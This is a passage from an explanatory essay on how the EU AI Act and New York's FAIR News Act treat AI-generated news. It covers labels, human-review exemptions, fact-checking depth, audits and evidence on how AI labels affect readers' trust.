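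The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A publishing group with a turnover of €1 billion would risk a fine of up to €30 million, but a local publisher with €2 million would risk at most €60,000. The authorities have to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate, so a single unlabelled article is unlikely to lead to a fine near the maximum.

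If a twenty-minute check costs €10, as in the earlier example, €60,000 would pay for 6,000 checks. A small publisher that thought only about money would skip the checks unless it expected at least one maximum fine for every 6,000 articles. Any publisher that wants to avoid both the checks and the fine can instead add a label disclosing that it used AI, which takes seconds, and would leave the label off only if it expected readers to care.

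AI text that was already online before 2 August 2026 needs no label, but an article that a newsroom generated in July and published in September needed a label or a qualifying review. By early December the rules had applied for only four months. The Commission intends to revise its Guidelines as authorities gain experience and the Court of Justice interprets the Article.

### New York's FAIR News Act

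The New York State Assembly's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in news act* (2025), a bill from August 2025, took a different approach. In separate sections, it would have required both a label and human review for AI-generated news. Before a news organisation could publish anything that AI had created "in whole or in material part", a human worker with the authority to approve, deny or modify it would have had to review it, and the reviewed content would still have needed a label.

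This version had one clear advantage over the European rule, because a newsroom could not have avoided the label by claiming a review. A nominal review would therefore not have hidden anything from readers. But the bill set no standard for the review. It required the worker to have authority but did not mention checking facts or knowing the subject, so someone with the power to reject a text could have approved it in a minute.

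The bill would also have required employers to tell their journalists how they used AI, restricted replacing staff with AI, and protected confidential sources. Its sponsors, Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic, were still promoting the review requirement in early 2026 in the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR News Act*.

The legislature removed all of this before the final vote. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1. The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), requires a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The state's attorney general can demand documents and ask a court to stop further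 violations. The penalty is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, far below the European maximum.

The NewsGuild-CWA and the unions for screenwriters, actors and directors supported the bill. Publishers and broadcasters opposed it even after the cuts. In its *NY Legislative Update*, the New York State Broadcasters Association objects that liability would depend on the tool and not on whether the story was accurate. A station could also be liable for a national or international story from an outside supplier, even if it didn't know AI had written it. In Europe, by contrast, the newspaper has no duty to label HydroNova's AI-written release. New York's approach would impose that duty, but it would also make local newsrooms liable for AI use they often can't discover.

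Hilke Schellman, who teaches journalism at New York University, told Ethics and Journalism that newsrooms would not know where "substantial" use begins. It is unclear, for instance, whether using AI for research would count. European publishers have a similar problem, but they can avoid it by reviewing everything properly, which would not help publishers in New York.

The final bill exempts content from labelling if it is eligible for copyright registration. Under American federal guidance, a work that contains AI-generated material can qualify if a human contributed enough of the authorship, which the Copyright Office decides case by case. Opponents disagree about the exemption's effect. The Broadcasters Association thinks the law might change little, because nearly everything that stations broadcast is eligible. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026),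 an opinion article from a think tank that favours limited government, predicts that uncertain newsrooms would label everything or give up AI, and that the smallest would suffer most.

The EU exemption depends on checking the text, while New York's depends on human authorship. If an editor checks every claim in an AI draft, finds them all correct and publishes the draft unchanged, she has probably added no authorship, so the article would need a label in New York but not in the EU. If another editor rewrites the draft stylishly but checks nothing, his article might escape the label in New York but would need one in the EU. The New York exemption is closer to a measure of text overlap and has the same weakness, because an editor can reword an error without correcting it.

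The FAIR News Act was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when R Street published its article on 1 October 2026. She has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and it would take effect 60 days after becoming law. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she considered that bill too broad because it also covered artistic and expressive content, and thought it might violate free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act applies only to news media, but its definition includes entertainment programming, so part of the same objection may apply.

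## How deep a review would have to go

The European Commission requires reviewers to check facts but does not specify which evidence they must consult. The evidence they use strongly affects how much work the review takes and which errors they can find.

### Five levels of review

Suppose that a language model writes the swimming pool article from a press release by the council. The editor could review the draft at any of these levels:

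| Level | What the editor does | Errors the editor can find |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Approves the text after a glance, or without reading it | Only those obvious at a glance |
| Language edit | Corrects spelling, grammar and style | Misspellings, contradictions within the text, sums that don't add up |
| Source comparison | Compares the draft with the material the model worked from | Altered quotations, changed figures, invented details, lost attributions |
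| Independent check | Compares claims with evidence that the supplier did not select | False or misleading claims in the supplied material |
| New reporting | Interviews people, visits places, obtains documents | Important facts missing from both the draft and the release |

Comparing a draft with the press release it came from cannot show that the release is false, because a figure the council made up would appear in both. To check the figure, the editor needs a document or a person whose information does not come from the press office.

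A more demanding kind of review doesn't automatically cover the others. An editor who reads only the council's budget will miss a quotation that the model altered. A reporter who spends an afternoon at the pool might learn that 300 schoolchildren have swimming lessons there, which no check of the draft would reveal because the draft doesn't mention it. But the reporter could still overlook the wrong figure.

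How deep the review has to go depends mainly on what the model worked from. If it translated or shortened an article that the newsroom had already checked, comparing its text with the original should be enough. The European Commission gives an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of text that qualifies for the exemption, provided that a human has reviewed the translation. If the model rewrote a company's press release, the important claims also need an independent check. New reporting makes for better journalism, but requiring it for the exemption would be unreasonable, because a publisher would then have to label an accurate, fully checked article merely because nobody had added to it.

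### How much checking removes most of the errors

A simple model gives an idea of the work involved. An article contains n factual claims, and each has the same probability e of being wrong in the draft. The editor checks a share c of the claims and catches a share d of the errors among them. The catch rate for the whole draft is then c × d, and the chance that the published article still contains at least one error is:

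1 − (1 − e(1 − cd))^n

Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written. If an article has 15 claims, 41% corresponds to an error rate of about 3.5% per claim, and 5% to about 0.34%. To lower the first rate to the second, editors would have to remove about nine in ten errors, so cd must be about 0.9. The number of claims has little effect on this result, as the required catch rate is 0.88 for an article with one claim and 0.90 for an article with 50.

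| Catch rate for the whole draft (cd) | Articles that still contain an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| One-third | 30% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

If each check takes four minutes, checking 90% of 15 claims takes 54 minutes. That is enough only if the editor catches every error in the claims checked. An editor who catches 95% of those errors would need 57 minutes, and for one who catches fewer than 90%, even checking every claim would not be enough. An editor who checked all 15 claims but caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors did with the AI-drafted replies, would still publish an error in 30% of articles.

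Newsquest's AI-assisted reporters have about 31 minutes for a whole story. If they spent all of that time checking claims, they would cover seven per story and leave errors in about 24% of articles.

The four minutes are a guess. An editor can confirm a date in seconds, while a savings figure might take an afternoon of phone calls. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a language model that has misread one table will probably get several figures wrong. If every flawed article contained three errors and the editor caught each with a probability of 0.9, 27% of the flawed articles, or 11% of all articles, would still contain at least one error. Many editors who found one wrong figure would check the others more carefully, which would lower the 11%.

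The 41% starting point comes from published articles, so the 54 minutes would be on top of any checks editors had already made. Newer models may need less checking. If only 10% of drafts contained an error, editors could reduce that to 5% with a catch rate of 0.51, which would take about 31 minutes per article.

Editors can do better than the model's estimate by choosing what to check. If five of the 15 claims carried four-fifths of the risk, checking those five perfectly would take 20 minutes and leave an error in about 10% of articles. Editors could start by looking for invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates, which are among Russell and colleagues' examples of typical errors.

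### Magazine fact-checkers

Some magazines have checked articles claim by claim for decades. At *The New Yorker*, checkers who did not write the article confirm its factual statements with documents, the writer's notes and calls to the people involved. A local newsroom can't afford a separate checking department, but it can copy the method. An editor could underline every name, number, date and quotation in an AI draft and tick each one off only after finding it in a source. This makes unchecked claims easy to see and requires no special software.

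Even a large fact-checking department can miss fabrications. In December 2018 the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, which had one of the best-known checking departments in the world, admitted that its reporter Claas Relotius had invented people and scenes in many of his articles. The checkers largely had to take his word for conversations that nobody else had witnessed. But he had also written a false portrait of Fergus Falls, Minnesota, and two residents later published a list of its errors, many of which a phone call to the town could have exposed.

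### "Meaningful" human involvement

Data protection law in the EU and Britain restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own, such as rejecting a job application. The restrictions do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, so regulators have had to work out what counts as meaningful involvement. The review exemption raises the same problem. The regulators' guidance does not cover the editing of news articles, but much of it would work there.

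Britain's regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the human has to:

- assess the decision while it is still possible to change it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand how the system works and where it fails;
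- take the relevant data into account.

These criteria apply to every decision, so checking a sample is not enough. An organisation should also record how the human was involved, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires no record of individual reviews. The British guidance was still a draft in March 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year (*AI and recruitment*).

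Organisations often misjudge their own reviews. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it examined believed their automated recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was deciding. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads mainly the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. An editor could easily develop a similar habit, reading AI articles about crime carefully but only skimming those about community events before approving them. The publisher might then say, sincerely but wrongly, that it reviews all its AI text.

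The Dutch Data Protection Authority consulted on how to organise such reviews in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and completed its guidelines by the end of July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The consultation document suggests asking how many cases a reviewer handles each day, how easily they can overrule the software and whether they suffer for doing so. It also describes "cognitive forcing", in which reviewers reach their own decision before they see the software's. An editor could do something similar by reading the council's minutes and writing down the vote, the date and the saving before opening the AI draft, so that the draft would have less influence on what they expected to find.

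The Dutch authority also cites a cautionary example from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups. A handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. They feared punishment for mistakes and rarely went against the algorithm. Editors might likewise make fewer corrections if managers used an edit log to blame them for errors.

### Notes and edit logs

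An editor can record each claim, the evidence consulted and the result. For the pool story, one line might read "€400,000 a year; council budget; wrong, covers four years; corrected". At 20 seconds a line, notes on 15 claims would add five minutes to the check. Russell and colleagues recommend a less detailed record, in which reporters keep notes or log their use of AI while writing, mainly to make disclosures more informative.

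Notes are also easy to fake, because a language model could write 15 convincing lines in seconds without anyone opening the budget. An auditor who looked up the cited documents would notice if the documents contradicted the article, but if the claims happened to be right, the auditor wouldn't notice that nobody had checked them.

Edit logs are harder to fake, at least over a long period. An auditor can compare the saved versions of articles to count how often an editor changed a name, number, date or quotation. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a factual error and an editor catches half of them. In 500 drafts she would correct 12 or 13, and the chance of her correcting none is about three in a million. If the log shows none, either the drafts were far more accurate than assumed or she was not really checking them.

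Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes similar advice from the British regulator, which is that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition protects careful reviewers who agree often because the drafts are accurate. Editors could still inflate the number of changes by turning "400 people" into "about 400 people", so someone would have to read a sample of the changes.

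### Random audits

An auditor can choose published AI articles at random and look for evidence that somebody reviewed each one. If 10% of a publisher's AI articles had no review, a sample of 29 would include at least one of them with a probability of 95%:

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95

Detecting a lower share of unreviewed articles requires a larger sample, 59 articles for a share of 5% and 149 for 2%. The sample hardly needs to grow with the publisher's output, so 29 articles would be enough to detect a share of 10% among either 900 stories a month or 9,000. This assumes that the auditor recognises every unreviewed article. An auditor who recognised only half of them would need 59 articles to have the same chance of detecting a share of 10%.

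An audit of this size is better at detecting unreviewed articles than at estimating how common they are. If one of the 29 articles is unreviewed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

Publishers could cheat by writing the notes after they learn which articles the auditor has chosen. The auditor should therefore choose only after publication and ask for time-stamped records immediately. A publisher could also leave its worst articles off the list of AI text. Drawing the sample from everything on the website would prevent this, but at most newspapers the auditor would spend most of their time on articles written by humans.

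### Planted errors

Notes, logs and audits are evidence that an editor did some work, but they don't measure how many errors that work would find. To test that, the Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers misleading data or outputs to see whether they object.

A newsroom could test its review by having someone outside the editing desk change one fact in an AI draft before the editor sees it. The publishing system would hold the approved article until that person had removed the error. If the draft gives the council's vote as 14 to 12 and the press release gives it as 14 to 11, an editor can find the error by comparing the two. To test whether editors check claims independently, the tester has to put the same false figure in the press release too.

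If editors catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 91%. If they catch 240 of 300, the range narrows to 75% to 84%. Few local newsrooms could plant 300 errors, but far fewer are enough to expose a nominal review, because an editor who truly catches 80% of errors would miss five planted errors in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts.

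A publisher could make the test too easy by planting obvious errors, such as a misspelling of the mayor's name, or by telling the desk when to expect it. An outside body could reduce both problems by choosing the errors and the dates. Editors may also stop looking once they have found the planted error. If the hold on publication fails, a planted error could reach readers, so testers should avoid errors involving accusations, medical advice or anything urgent.

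The Dutch authority notes that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software. It wants organisations to be able to assess the quality of reviews without punishing people for mistakes. A newsroom could do this by reporting only the share of errors the desk as a whole catches.

### What a label costs in readers' trust

A publisher that can't spend 54 minutes reviewing an article can label it as AI-generated instead. Whether it does so depends partly on how much trust it expects to lose by labeling it.

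The loss of credibility seems small on average. Wang and Huang combined 30 experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* and found that readers considered news slightly less credible if they thought a machine had written it. Kim, Lee and Park also found a small penalty in a more recent analysis of 31 studies. The penalty was larger when a human had actually written the text, so the word "AI" must lower readers' opinion even when none of the prose is machine-written. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* reviewed 47 studies and found that the effect on credibility was mostly either absent or dependent on the circumstances. These results are compatible, because single studies often fail to detect a small average effect.

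The penalty may depend on what readers think the label means. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarises Altay and Gilardi's experiment on headlines, in which people took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted". *Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) found that American readers trusted labelled articles less, even though they rated them no less accurate or fair. The effect shrank when the articles came with a list of sources.

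If readers dislike the lack of supervision, publishers might try to avoid the penalty by mentioning their review. Prajod and colleagues tested labels that did so. They gave 34 people short news articles and asked whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. Without a label, 17 of the 34 said yes. Of the 18 who then read largely AI-written articles with a detailed label stating that human editors had reviewed the final version, only four said yes. A one-line label had little effect on trust, but it led people to check sources more often.

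The study was small, and all participants read the unlabelled articles first, so fatigue may explain some of the decline. The detailed label also differed from the short one in several ways, so we can't tell whether the sentence about review made any difference. Still, the result gives publishers little reason to expect a reward for telling readers about a careful review, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed label.

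Making labels compulsory probably won't remove the penalty either. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Leaving the label off doesn't guarantee trust, though. In an experiment on news images by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), interest in the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought a picture was AI-generated, even if it was a real photograph.

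Labels are also a poor substitute for checking. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy arguments persuaded people equally well with or without a label. The Debrief describes a study in which 433 people rated social media posts about science. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible but often made false ones seem more credible. Telling readers that AI wrote an article therefore does not necessarily help them judge whether it is true.

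Even a small loss of trust can encourage nominal review. At €30 an hour, the 54-minute check costs €27 and a one-minute sign-off costs 50 cents. If a label cost the publisher €5 in lost readers and subscriptions, a publisher that followed the rules would choose the label over the check. But signing the article off and claiming the exemption would save €4.50 compared with the label, unless the risk of a fine or public embarrassment was worth at least that much per article. Without some chance that an outsider will test the review, the nominal sign-off is the cheapest choice and the worst for readers, who get neither a label nor a thorough check.

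### Small newsrooms, secret sources and urgent news

**Cost.** A local newsroom that publishes 20 AI articles a day would need 18 hours a day to check them at 54 minutes each. This is a strong objection to applying the same depth to everything, but most articles don't need it. A bake sale notice with three claims would take 12 minutes. The depth could depend on who supplied the material and how much harm an error might do:

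| AI text | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Translation or summary of an article the newsroom has already checked | Source comparison |
| Notice of a local event | Source comparison, plus the date and place confirmed with the venue |
| Company's claim about health, safety or the environment | Source comparison, plus independent evidence for the main claims |
| Accusation against a named person | Independent check of every claim, including a call to that person |

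Publishers would be tempted to classify too many articles as low-risk, so an auditor should also check their classifications. A small newspaper can't test HydroNova's filter itself, but it can ask the company for its test report and a scientist for an opinion. If it gets neither, it can leave the claim out or label the article.

If 18 hours is still too much after this, the newsroom can label some of the articles or publish fewer. Both options have drawbacks, but an exemption for reviewed text shouldn't cover articles that nobody had time to review.

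Detailed notes could expose a confidential source. This risk is small for most AI text, because press releases, council minutes and company announcements are not secret. When a reporter does rely on a confidential source, the note can read "confirmed with a confidential source" and the reporter can keep the name in their own files. Auditors would have to accept that they cannot verify such notes, but it would be suspicious if a publisher used them for a large share of its rewritten press releases.

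Governments should not be able to inspect newsrooms at will. Press councils, the self-regulatory bodies that handle complaints in many European countries, could carry out the audits instead and give the authorities only the result, without notes or drafts. But publishers often fund these councils, which may make them lenient, and some publishers do not belong to one. An audit that re-checks 29 articles at 54 minutes each would also take about 26 hours, so a council with a small staff could audit only a few publishers a month.

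An hour of review may make an urgent text, such as a storm warning, arrive too late. The publisher can first check the few details that people will act on, such as the place, the time and the emergency number, and publish the text with a label. It can remove the label once an editor has checked the rest. This arrangement seems compatible with the Commission's Guidelines, although they don't discuss it, because the exemption depends on whether the text has undergone review.

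An AI label does not tell readers which parts of a text nobody has checked. A newspaper could add a sentence such as "We have not seen the test results behind the company's figure" next to the claim. It could do the same when it prints a press release without using AI, although the AI Act requires nothing from it in that case. Such a sentence would help readers more than a general statement about AI, but publishers may fear that it would make readers trust them less. Fifteen of Prajod and colleagues' participants suggested a compromise, a short label that readers can open for more detail.
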